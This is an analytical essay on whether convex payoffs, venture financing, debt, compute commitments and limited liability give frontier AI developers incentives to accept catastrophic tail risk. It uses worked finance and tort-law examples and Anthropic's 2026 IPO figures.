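# Convex Payoffs, Venture Finance and Winner-Take-All Markets as Inducements to Risk-Taking by AI Developers

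## The argument and the terms it uses

A convex payoff curves upward, so its holder gains on average when outcomes are more spread out around the same mean. The standard example is a stock option, whose holder can gain without limit but can lose no more than they paid for it. Economists use the idea to explain why some people take gambles with a company or fund that others with money in it would refuse. Writers on law, economics and AI policy now apply it to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. They worry that the way these companies raise money and the size of the prize for coming first lead the companies to accept too much tail risk. A tail risk is a low-probability outcome with extreme losses, here chiefly a catastrophe caused by AI.

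The reasoning has five steps, which short statements of it tend to run together:

1. The people who own or finance frontier developers hold convex payoffs.
2. Convex payoffs make variance valuable to those who hold them.
3. These people, or the managers who act for them, choose the company's strategy accordingly.
4. In AI, the high-variance strategies also carry more tail risk.
5. Much of the resulting loss falls on others.

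If all five premises hold, frontier developers accept more danger of catastrophe than they would if their owners bore losses as fully as they enjoy gains. The premises differ in kind, and someone can accept several of them and still reject the conclusion. For example, if only premise 4 fails, AI companies are just risky investments, and if only premise 5 fails, the owners are gambling with their own property.

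### Payoffs, spreads and options

A payoff is what the holder of a claim receives in each possible outcome. The mean of an uncertain outcome is the average of its possible values, weighted by probability. Its variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which measures how widely the possible values are spread.

A mean-preserving spread is a change that makes outcomes more variable without changing their average. Suppose a company will certainly be worth 100 next year, so the mean is 100 and the variance is 0. If it will instead be worth either 50 or 150, with equal chance, the mean is still 100, but each outcome is 50 away from it, so the variance is 2,500.

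A claim that pays whatever exceeds 100 is worth 0 on the first company, because it pays nothing. On the second, it pays nothing half the time and 50 the other half, so it is worth 25 on average. The two companies have the same average value, so the difference in the claim's worth comes entirely from the wider spread of outcomes.

This claim has the payoff of a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price (the strike, here 100). For example, when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its banks held an option on 147 million extra shares at the offer price of $83, according to Anthropic (2026). The shares ended their first day of trading at $97.17 (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). At that price the option was worth $14.17 a share, and the banks used it in full. If the shares had dropped to $70, the banks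 could have let the option lapse.

The general rule is Jensen's inequality, after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen. In words: when a payoff curves upward, the average of the payoffs is at least as large as the payoff at the average outcome. In notation, with *X* for the uncertain outcome, *f* for the convex payoff and E for the average:

E[*f*(*X*)] ≥ *f*(E[*X*])

In the example, the left side is 25 and the right side is 0. With a straight-line payoff, such as a tenth of the company's final value, the two sides are equal and the spread makes no difference.

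The holder of the claim has no reason to care how bad the bad outcome is. If the company is worth 30 or 150, instead of 50 or 150, its mean value falls to 90, making it worse than the safe company, but the claim still pays 25 on average. The average payoff would be the same if the bad outcome were a loss of a million. A holder who looks only at this claim will therefore accept gambles that destroy value overall, as long as the losses occur below the strike.

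The 25 comes from whoever owns the rest of the company, meaning its value up to 100. That owner was sure of getting 100 before the spread and gets 75 on average after it.

A call option's payoff bends only at the strike, so a gamble whose outcomes all fall on one side of the strike does not raise the average payoff. With a strike of 100, if the company is equally likely to be worth 150 or 250, the option pays 50 or 150. The average is 100, the same as the option would pay if the company were certain to be worth 200. The incentive to gamble therefore depends heavily on whether the company is worth about as much as the strike or twenty times as much. This comparison also considers only average payoffs. A person with nearly everything they own in a single company may dislike the gamble anyway, since losing it all would hurt them more than doubling it would please them.

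### How a start-up is financed

The founders of a start-up hold common stock, or ordinary shares, and usually give employees some of it or options to buy it. Venture capital funds then invest in several rounds, and large corporations often invest in the later ones. The funds receive preferred stock, which carries rights that common stock lacks. In *Risk Seeking Governance*, the law professors Brian Broughman and Matt Wansley describe the traditional explanation for this arrangement, which is that a fund knows less about the company than its founders do and fears that they will run it for their own benefit. The fund protects itself through equity for founders and staff, staged investment, preferred stock and board seats. If the company does well, it is eventually sold or listed on a stock exchange. When it lists, preferred stock normally converts into common stock and the public can buy shares.

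The most important of the fund's extra rights, for the present purpose, is the liquidation preference: the right to be paid a set sum before common shareholders when the company is sold or wound up. Say a fund invests 40 for a 40% stake and may take either its 40 back or its 40% share of the price. If a buyer pays 40, the fund takes everything and the founders get nothing. If a buyer pays 50, the founders get 10, where a plain 60% share would have given them 30. At 1,000 the fund prefers its percentage, and the founders collect 600. Between 40 and 100 the founders' stock pays exactly what a call option with a strike of 40 would pay. (Above 100, where the fund switches to its percentage, the founders' payoff rises less steeply, so it isn't convex all the way up.)

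In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023), Broughman and Wansley argue that this shape encourages founders to take risks as well as protecting the fund. The preference reduces what founders receive from a mediocre sale and raises their percentage of a huge one, so it "rewards founders who pursue high-risk strategies". The higher percentage makes sense if a fund protected by the preference will accept a smaller stake for the same money. On this view, the contract is partly a way to get founders to take more risk, which is a stronger claim than saying that founders hold something like an option.

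The payoff on shares alone can be a poor guide to what a corporate investor wants. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, an article from the European Corporate Governance Institute, points out that big technology companies often invest in AI start-ups for reasons other than a financial return, and that some shareholders earn their money through side dealings with the company. For example, a chipmaker that owns shares in an AI developer and also sells it chips gains from the developer's spending even if the shares do not rise in value.

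### The frontier developers and their owners

Anthropic is now the clearest case of a frontier developer with public shareholders. On 18 November 2026 it priced its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, called it the first pure-play maker of frontier models to go public. Trading began on Nasdaq the next day, and the sale closed on 20 November. The sale raised about $93.5 billion before fees, the most any company has raised by listing. Anthropic sold another $26 billion of a separate, non-voting class of stock to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC.

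The price has moved a lot since. On the first day the shares opened at $111.50, touched $114.99 and had dropped to about $95 by mid-afternoon. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) carried one explanation, that investors hold "wildly different opinions" about the company's future profits. Such disagreement suggests that the range of plausible outcomes is wide, although it is not the same as variance. On 3 December the shares reached $122.14 during trading, which valued the company at nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), from the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, gave only $1.57 trillion for the same day at a similar price. That figure implies about 13 billion shares where the others imply 18 billion, so it probably leaves out some classes of stock.

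Anthropic's obligations are harder to assess. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reported $6.2 billion of debt, which is small compared with a market value of around $2 trillion. But the company has also signed leases and other deals that commit it to paying about $900 billion for computers and the facilities to run them, with $70 billion of that due within twelve months. Several of the companies that bought the non-voting stock make chips or rent out computing power.

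OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company was struggling to raise $20 billion at an asking valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more it had hoped for in September. Some analysts think it will have to ask for less. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027. It reported an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one quarter, so it depends on new money from lenders, private investors or, eventually, the stock market.

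The other large American developers belong to companies that also have other businesses. SpaceX, which builds AI models as well as rockets, listed in June 2026 and was worth about $1.95 trillion in mid-November, according to ABC News. Google and Meta have been publicly traded for many years and own enormous businesses in search and social media. Unlike Anthropic's shareholders, Google's also own part of a search business, so their shares would keep much of their value if a bet on AI failed.

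### What each premise needs

Premises 1 and 2 are matters of contract and arithmetic, and the analysis of both starts with corporate finance. Shareholders in a company with debts hold something like a call option on the company's assets, but it is an open question how close the value of AI companies' assets is to the strike price. Venture funds bear on premise 1 in a different way because their returns follow a power law, with a few investments producing most of the total gain. The stakes of founders and employees also bear on premise 1, as do the caps that some AI companies have set on what a stake may earn.

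A payoff can also be convex without such a contract, if finishing first in the market earns far more than finishing second. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI development as increasingly like a "winner-take-all" contest, in which the first company to reach a key capability collects a disproportionate reward. This matters for premise 1 because, if AI markets do work this way, even a developer with no debt and only common stock would face a convex payoff.

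Premise 3 is much harder to establish because it is a claim about conduct. Broughman and Wansley hold that venture funds "push managers to take risks", which would directly support the premise if it describes the funds behind AI companies. But people also take risks for other reasons. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), on insurance as a way to regulate frontier AI, treats the leaders of these companies as basically rational people who believe that winning the race to artificial general intelligence all but decides the fate of humanity. Someone with that belief might hurry even on a fixed salary. Evidence from venture funds and founders can show what the incentives are, but only the record of what AI developers have done can help separate the effect of the payoffs from the effects of belief, mission and rivalry.

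Premise 4 links business risk to the risk of catastrophe, but a company can take one without the other. A company that stakes its budget on an unproven way of training models takes a large business risk but may not add to the danger of catastrophe. Dropping a month of safety testing to ship on schedule may make a company's revenue steadier while raising the danger for everyone. The argument works only if the two risks go together often enough to matter. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* offers some support. It argues that competition leads frontier companies to neglect research on catastrophic tail risks, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. This evidence of haste supports premise 4 only to the extent that haste is also the high-variance choice. To judge that, we need a closer comparison of business risk, bankruptcy and extinction.

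Premise 5 concerns who bears the losses. That depends partly on limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, which matters most when a company causes more harm than it can pay for. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks. Even in a scenario where companies and governments adopt cost-effective safeguards, the estimated probability of a catastrophic outcome stayed above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five. The study describes the costs of AI risks as "currently borne externally", meaning by people outside the companies.

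However, a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the shareholders too, so the loss would not fall only on others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race with this feature, in which the shared loss is identical in every competitor's payoff and so cancels out of the comparison that determines when each of them moves.

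## Shares as options: how shareholders gain from risk at lenders' expense

When a company borrows, it promises its lenders a fixed sum, and its shareholders own whatever is left over. If the company does very well, the lenders still get only the fixed sum. If it fails, the shareholders lose their shares and the lenders bear the rest of the loss. Shareholders can therefore gain from a gamble that makes the company as a whole worth less. Economists call this risk-shifting, or asset substitution, because the shareholders replace the safe assets that the lenders thought they were financing with riskier ones.

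### A gamble that costs lenders more than shareholders gain

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, asked why large companies are not each owned by one person with a tiny stake and financed almost entirely by borrowing. Part of their answer is that nobody would lend on those terms, because an entrepreneur who put in $10,000 and borrowed $100 million would have a strong incentive to choose projects with huge payoffs and very little chance of success. They compared this to playing poker with money borrowed at a fixed rate of interest, when the player can lose only a small stake of their own.

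Suppose a firm owes 100 and must choose between two projects. The safe one will leave the firm worth 120. The risky one is equally likely to leave it worth 200 or nothing.

| | Whole firm (average) | Lenders (average) | Shareholders (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Risky project | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Change | −20 | −50 | +30 |

The risky project wastes 20 on average, but shareholders still prefer it because they gain 30 at the lenders' expense. The lenders also bear the waste.

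In Jensen and Meckling's example, the two projects are equally valuable and differ only in variance. An owner who chooses the project before selling the debt has no reason to prefer either one, because the buyers know which project they are financing. But if the owner borrows first, they can promise the low-variance project, sell the bonds at the price for that project, and then switch to the high-variance one.

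Jensen and Meckling argue that lenders who expect the switch will pay only what the debt is worth under the riskier project. In the example above, ignoring interest, they would pay 50 for a promise of 100. The owner would then have 50 in cash and shares worth 50, or 100 in all. An owner who could convince lenders that the firm would take the safe project would have 100 in cash and shares worth 20, or 120 in all. An owner who can't convince them therefore bears the whole loss of 20 from taking the riskier project.

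This gives owners a reason to accept limits on the risks they can take. Loan contracts often include covenants (conditions the borrower must keep), collateral, and early repayment dates that force the borrower to ask for funding again. Risk-shifting is most likely where these protections fail, for example because lenders misjudged the borrower or its position worsened after the loan. It is also likely where the people who bear the loss never agreed to any contract, such as members of the public harmed by a company.

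### Equity as a call option on the firm

Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for pricing options in 1973, and they saw that it also applied to the shares of a company with debts. Robert Merton extended the idea in papers of 1973 and 1974. In the simplest version the company has one debt, which falls due on a single date. Let *V* be the value of the whole firm on that date and *D* the amount it owes. Then:

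equity at maturity = max(*V* − *D*, 0)

debt at maturity = min(*V*, *D*)

The two always add up to *V*. In effect, the shareholders hold a call option on the firm with a strike price of *D*. They can pay the lenders and keep the rest, or let the lenders have the firm.

Before the debt falls due, the shares are worth more than this payoff would be at today's value of the firm, because the firm's value may still rise. With *V* now standing for the firm's value today, Merton's model gives:

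equity today = *V* · N(*d*₁) − *D* · e^(−*rT*) · N(*d*₂)

*d*₁ = [ln(*V*/*D*) + (*r* + *σ*²/2)*T*] / (*σ*√*T*), and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − *σ*√*T*

Here *T* is the number of years until the debt falls due, *r* is the riskless interest rate, and *σ* is the volatility of the firm's value, roughly the percentage by which it tends to move in a year. N(*x*) is the probability that a variable with a standard bell-curve distribution falls below *x*. Raising *σ* with everything else fixed always raises the value of the shares. The firm's total value hasn't changed, so the debt loses exactly what the shares gain.

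The formula assumes that a firm's value moves without sudden jumps and that the shareholders take nothing out before the debt falls due. Real companies have many debts with different due dates. The model is still useful for seeing which companies have a large incentive to gamble and which have hardly any.

### How much debt it takes

Suppose a firm is worth 1,000 and its managers adopt a strategy that will leave it worth 500 or 1,500 with equal chance. Its average value is unchanged. If the firm owes 50, its shares were worth 950 before the change and will be worth 450 or 1,450 afterwards, which is still 950 on average. The shareholders gain nothing on average, because the lenders get their 50 back in either case.

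If the same firm owes 900, its shares are worth 100 before it takes the risk. Afterwards, they pay nothing half the time and 600 the other half, or 300 on average. The shareholders' average payoff has tripled, while the lenders' has fallen from 900 to 700.

How much shareholders gain from risk depends on leverage, meaning debt as a share of the firm's total value. Merton's formula gives the same result for a full range of outcomes. The table again uses a firm worth 1,000, with debt due in five years and an interest rate of zero. It shows the effect of doubling volatility from 30% to 60% a year.

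| Debt | Shares at 30% volatility | Shares at 60% volatility | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 951 | 0.1% |
| 400 | 616 | 710 | 15% |
| 900 | 303 | 524 | 73% |

With little debt, shareholders gain almost nothing even if volatility doubles, so a small drop in the firm's average value would deter them. In the bottom row, they would accept the extra volatility even if it destroyed a good part of the firm's value.

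### Franchise value

When a company fails, its shareholders also lose the value of its expected future profits, which its accounts may not show. A bank, for example, can expect to profit from its licence and loyal depositors for years. Economists call the value of these future profits franchise value.

This can reverse the choice in the first example. Suppose shareholders also keep future profits worth *F* if the firm survives, and lose them if it fails. The safe project now gives them 20 + *F*. The risky one gives them 50 + *F*/2, since they keep the future profits only half the time. The safe project is better for them whenever *F* is more than 60.

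Michael Keeley used this reasoning in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) to explain why few American banks failed for decades after deposit insurance began in the 1930s, even though it gave them an incentive to gamble. Insured depositors had little reason to charge a reckless bank more for their money. Keeley argued that rules limiting competition had made a bank's charter too valuable to risk, and that banks took on more risk with less capital once competition eroded that value. To test this, he compared large banks by their market value relative to their assets. The more valuable banks held more capital and paid lower interest on large deposits that the insurance did not fully cover, which suggests that depositors thought them safer.

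Franchise value makes up nearly all of a frontier developer's value. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter on revenue of just under $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace. Investors who valued the company at $1.5 trillion two months later were paying about 22 times that yearly revenue, almost entirely for profits that it has yet to make and that a failure would wipe out.

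But franchise value shouldn't be counted as a separate restraint from low leverage, because the market value of Anthropic's shares already includes the franchise. Keeley's account of the banks also suggests how the restraint could weaken. If rivals drive down the price of AI services, or if investors decide that only the leader will earn much, a developer in second place has a less valuable franchise to protect.

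### Do companies near bankruptcy gamble?

The theory makes its clearest prediction about companies in financial trouble, and the evidence on them is mixed.

In *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (2008), Assaf Eisdorfer found support in forty years of American data for the idea that distressed companies take risks at their lenders' expense. Healthy companies usually invest less when the future looks very uncertain, because they can gain by waiting to see what happens. Distressed companies invested more when they expected high volatility. Their investments also created less value in uncertain times, as one would expect if they were gambling with their lenders' money.

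Joshua Rauh's *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management* (2009) found that US employers with weak credit ratings and poorly funded pension plans kept more of the plans' money in government debt and cash, and less in shares, than strong employers with well-funded plans. The same pattern appeared within individual companies over time. Struggling employers had an incentive to do the opposite, because a public insurer pays most of the promised pensions when an employer goes bankrupt and its plan is short of money. They could move the plan into shares, benefit if the shares rose and leave the insurer with the shortfall if they fell. Rauh concluded that the wish to avoid costly financial distress explained much more of the variation in how plans invested than risk-shifting did.

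Erik Gilje reached a similar result for oil and gas producers in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (2016). These companies are useful to study because they choose between exploratory wells, which often turn out dry, and development wells in fields they already know. To separate the effect of debt from the effect of management, Gilje used changes in leverage that the companies had not chosen. As companies came closer to financial distress, they moved money away from exploratory wells. The reduction was largest in companies with short-term debt, bank loans and tight covenants.

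Gilje's evidence deserves more weight than Eisdorfer's on the central question, because Gilje could see how risky each kind of project was, while Eisdorfer inferred gambling from the total amount that firms invested. Neither result refutes the arithmetic showing that shareholders can gain from risk at lenders' expense. Gilje's differences between companies suggest that lenders often restrain their borrowers, as Jensen and Meckling expected them to try to do. Managers may also want to avoid bankruptcy for their own reasons, such as keeping their jobs. The incentive to take risks is often too weak to show in companies close to failure, so it is unlikely to have much influence on a company with little debt and plenty of cash.

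### What the AI developers owe

Anthropic has published more about its obligations than OpenAI has. Its $6.2 billion of debt at the end of June 2026 was all convertible notes held by Amazon, according to 董 (2026), in *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级*. The company could also draw on a $15 billion credit line arranged in September, and it had options to borrow up to $77 billion more from Amazon, Broadcom and Alphabet through convertible notes. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, gave the company's own debt at the end of June as zero, but that report came out before the filing and may have left out the convertible notes.

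A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, which weakens shareholders' incentive to gamble. In the earlier example, the firm owes 100. If the lender can swap that debt for 60% of the firm, it still takes the 100 under the safe project, because 60% of 120 is only 72. If the risky project succeeds, the lender converts and takes 120 of the 200, leaving shareholders with 80. Shareholders now average 40 from the risky project, so gambling earns them 20 more than playing safe, down from 30 more without conversion. If the lender could convert into 80% of the firm, shareholders would gain nothing by gambling.

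Anthropic's convertible notes have behaved much more like shares than like loans. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) attributes most of the company's $80 billion accounting loss in the first half of 2026 to a rise in the notes' value. An ordinary loan of a few billion dollars could not gain tens of billions in value because the borrower was doing well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the notes as "already de facto converted" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Amazon has begun exchanging $8 billion of notes that it bought between 2023 and 2025 for non-voting preferred stock, according to Amazon's accounts, cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors).

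The notes that Anthropic may issue to Broadcom, which makes its chips, are closer to ordinary debt unless Broadcom converts them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement for up to $42 billion, which Anthropic can't take in cash and may use only to pay rent on chips it leases from Broadcom. The interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. Interest is added to the debt every quarter, so at 9% the debt would double in just under eight years.

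Special-purpose companies outside Anthropic also issue debt, using the money to buy chips that they lease to Anthropic. The first of these deals was worth $35 billion, and Broadcom reportedly launched another, worth $63 billion, in October. An earlier plan for the second deal, then about $60 billion, consisted of $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt, which the borrower repays only after the senior debt (EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026)).

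In the first deal, Broadcom guaranteed everything except about $4.4 billion of junior debt, whose buyers depend directly on Anthropic. They received a yield of about 8.5%, against 5.75% on the senior debt, as 许 reported. Lenders charged the extra 2.75 points for risk, but we can't tell how much of that reflects fear that Anthropic will gamble and how much reflects ordinary doubt about its business. The rating agency KBRA gave Anthropic a BB+ for this deal, one step below the investment grade that many insurers and pension funds require. KBRA had little information and had to estimate the company's cash flow.

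All these sums are small beside the computing contracts. These contracts make up nearly all of the $900.9 billion of commitments in Anthropic's final prospectus, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). The commitments run until 2045, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion comes from the first version of the filing in October.

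SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, has more conventional debt. It committed in its prospectus to keeping an investment-grade rating, the kind of promise that Jensen and Meckling's borrower would want to make. All three large rating agencies then gave it one, and it sold $25 billion of bonds in June 2026. 董 notes that the bonds fell in price afterwards. This issue, which is not all that SpaceX owes, equals about 1.3% of the company's market value in mid-November.

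OpenAI is harder to judge because, as a private company, it has not had to publish a breakdown like Anthropic's. In *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*, Rao (2026) reports that both companies' bankers were pressing for investment-grade ratings in September. A company would seek such a rating if it expected to borrow a lot, so OpenAI's leverage may well rise.

### Which commitments act like debt

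A computing contract raises the shareholders' strike price only if the company has to pay even when it no longer wants the computers. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with either side free to leave on 90 days' notice, according to terms the programmer Simon Willison quoted from SpaceX's prospectus (Willison (2026)). The payments would total about $45 billion over three years, but Anthropic is bound for only three months at a time, or less than $4 billion.

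Most of the other contracts are firmer. In October Tully added up seven of them, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic could not cancel about $441 billion, or 70%. The final prospectus gave a larger total. Radar Digital reported that $186.2 billion of it was in contracts with unmet conditions or termination rights, which leaves about $715 billion in contracts without them.

Even a firm contract differs from a loan. A borrower has already received the money, whereas Anthropic pays for most of its computing power as it uses it. If Anthropic stopped paying, the supplier could rent the same chips to someone else and would lose only the difference in price. That difference could be very large in a general AI slump, because many customers would be giving up computers at once. Suppliers are therefore most exposed when Anthropic is most likely to fail.

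Anthropic's income is much less certain than its costs. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that businesses that pay by usage provided about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that many of its customers can cut back or leave with little notice. If demand fell, revenue would drop immediately, but most of the computing bill would remain. Anthropic has tried to make its income more certain by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts.

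Anthropic is in no immediate danger. The $70.7 billion due within twelve months is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace, but before the November share sale the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, more than twice what is due. Mowshowitz's count of $131 billion in hand, plus the $15 billion credit line, gives about the same total. Later years are more doubtful. Bond investors expect the large agencies to rate Anthropic below investment grade because of its spending commitments and uncertain future cash flow (International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026)).

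### The size of the incentive

Counting only conventional debt, Anthropic's shareholders would gain almost nothing at their lenders' expense if the company took more risk. The $6.2 billion of debt was about 0.4% of the company's value at the offer price, far below even the 5% in the top row of the table above, and its holder can convert it into shares.

The computing commitments raise Anthropic's leverage, though by less than their size suggests. If we treat all $900.9 billion as debt and add it to the $1.5 trillion that investors paid for the shares, leverage is about 38%. This is close to the middle row of the table, where doubling the volatility raised the value of the shares by 15%. The 38% is an upper estimate, because it counts contracts that Anthropic can cancel and treats a payment due in 2045 as if it were due today. Counting only the $441 billion that Tully found to be firm gives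 leverage of about 23%.

Even on the upper estimate, shareholders gain at the suppliers' expense only if the whole enterprise loses more than 60% of its value. Technology companies have lost that much before, so the option is worth something. But if the enterprise loses less, shareholders bear the whole loss. A strategy that greatly reduced Anthropic's average value would therefore be a poor trade for them.

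That would change if the shares fell and the commitments stayed the same. If Anthropic's shares dropped by 80% from the offer price, they would be worth $300 billion, and the same upper estimate of leverage would be 75%. Shareholders would then have a strong reason to back a long shot, such as spending the remaining cash on one enormous training run. The theory therefore applies more to a developer in a slump than to one that has just raised a record sum. OpenAI may be closer to that position, since it has heavy losses and trouble raising money at the price it wants, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing which of its commitments are firm.

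The theory also assumes that whoever chooses the strategy acts for the shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no claim on profits, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. Public shareholders who wanted a riskier strategy would therefore have little power to demand one. The founders also own ordinary shares, though, so they would still benefit if greater risk made those shares more valuable.

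Finally, the lenders and suppliers who lose in this theory chose to deal with the company and can protect themselves. Anthropic's banks, for example, charge more under its $15 billion credit line if its credit rating is lower, and they give up their guarantees and collateral only if at least two of the three large agencies rate it investment grade. The classical theory of conflict between shareholders and creditors therefore explains little of the risk that well-funded AI developers accept today. It would explain more if the developers' value fell sharply while they still owed hundreds of billions of dollars for computers.

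## Harms larger than the company can pay for

A company can shift risk onto other people without borrowing. If it injures people and owes them more than it has, limited liability protects its shareholders from paying the difference. The victims receive whatever the company is worth and bear the rest of the loss (the uncovered harm) themselves, as lenders do when a borrower fails.

Let *V* be what the company would be worth without any claims against it, and *H* the harm it owes for. Then:

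owners' payoff = max(*V* − *H*, 0)

This is the formula for shares in an indebted company, with *H* in place of the debt. But a company's debt is fixed in advance, while *H* depends on how careful the company is. Lenders who expect a company to gamble also charge it more interest, so the owners pay for the waste. People whom an AI system might injure don't set an interest rate or negotiate a covenant, so the owners can keep the gain from a gamble that does more harm than good overall.

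### A lab that can hurry

Suppose a lab with no debts chooses between caution and speed. Caution leaves the lab worth $1 trillion and harms nobody. Speed makes it worth $1.2 trillion, with a 5% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm.

| | Caution | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the lab before claims | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 250 |
| Part of the harm the lab can pay | 0 | 60 |
| Uncovered harm | 0 | 190 |
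| Worth to owners under limited liability | 1,000 | 1,140 |
| Worth to owners under full liability | 1,000 | 950 |

Under limited liability, owners who choose speed have a 95% chance of keeping 1,200 and a 5% chance of ending up with nothing, for an average of 1,140. If they had to pay the remaining claims themselves, they would lose another 3,800 in the bad case. That would lower their average by 190, which is enough to reverse their choice.

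Owners with full liability would hurry only if the chance of harm were below 4%, while those with limited liability would hurry at any chance up to almost 17%. Under limited liability, speed would still be worth 1,140 to the owners even if the harm were 50,000.

These numbers are invented, but a frontier developer could pay for some real disasters and not others. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. After its November share sale, Anthropic had enough money on paper to pay for damage on the scale of Katrina. Its market value in early December was about an eighth of the cost of the pandemic. Victims could not collect even that much, since the shares would collapse after such an accident and any lenders with collateral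 would be paid first.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a person judgment-proof if they can't pay what a court orders them to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that would make them liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make them liable for $30,000.

In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses a level of care, *x*, which costs them *x*. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as care rises, though each extra unit of care helps less than the one before. An accident does harm *ℓ*, and the injurer has assets *y*. The best level of care for society minimises:

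*x* + *p*(*x*) · *ℓ*

An injurer who must pay for any accident, and who cares only about the average outcome, minimises this instead:

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *y*

If *y* is smaller than *ℓ*, preventing accidents saves the injurer less than it saves society, so the injurer takes too little care, or none if *y* is small enough. For example, suppose the hurrying lab could reduce the chance of harm from 5% to 4% by spending 20 on safety tests. The tests would prevent harm of 50 on average but save the owners only about 12, so the owners would skip them.

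Judgment-proof injurers also take up too many dangerous activities. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that negligence gives judgment-proof injurers a stronger incentive to be careful, because reasonable care frees them from liability. If a court would accept the lab's safety tests as reasonable care, a lab that ran them would be worth 1,180 to its owners whether or not an accident happened. That is more than 1,140, so they would pay for the tests. But they would still hurry, because they would pay for none of the remaining expected harm of 200. Once we subtract that harm, speed with the tests is worth only 980,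 while caution is worth 1,000.

Ramakrishnan uses this reasoning in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to argue against strict liability for AI catastrophes. Suppose a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but a disaster would do $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. The developer has no reason to choose the milder risk under strict liability, but it does under negligence, because the extra precaution might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care.

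The law professor Gabriel Weil has objected that negligence law cannot hold a developer liable for deciding to build a dangerous system if no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a court could treat the release itself as careless. Even if Ramakrishnan is right, a court that found the lab careless for hurrying could take no more than the 1,200 the lab was worth, and hurrying would still be worth 1,140 to the owners.

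### Courts, customers and other investments

The example assumes that a court would make the lab pay everything it has. If the victims won only half the time, speed would be worth 1,170 to the owners, so doubtful liability strengthens the incentive to hurry. Victims have to prove that the model caused their losses and, under negligence, that the developer was careless. Winning is harder still when someone misuses a model. As Ramakrishnan notes, American courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous items strictly liable for what buyers do with them.

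The first lawsuits concern much smaller harms. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him and that the company had rushed it to market over the objections of safety staff. OpenAI could pay the damages in a case like this, so we will learn little from the outcome about how courts would handle claims from millions of people.

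Shareholders may also worry that an accident would drive away customers or bring stricter regulation. These worries don't add to the deterrent if the accident bankrupts the lab, because the owners' shares are then already worthless. They matter more for smaller accidents. In the example, speed gains the owners 140. If it also risked a scandal that cost the lab 400 in lost business, the chance of the scandal would have to exceed 35% to outweigh that gain. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that the damage lawsuits do to companies' reputations deters them more than the money they have to pay. We should therefore expect developers to take more care over frequent, visible harms than over a rare catastrophe.

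A shareholder with many other holdings has a better reason for restraint. Suppose an investor owns 1% of the lab and 1% of everything the catastrophe would damage. Speed earns this investor 1.4 on average through the lab but costs them 1.9 in uncovered harm to their other property, so they prefer caution.

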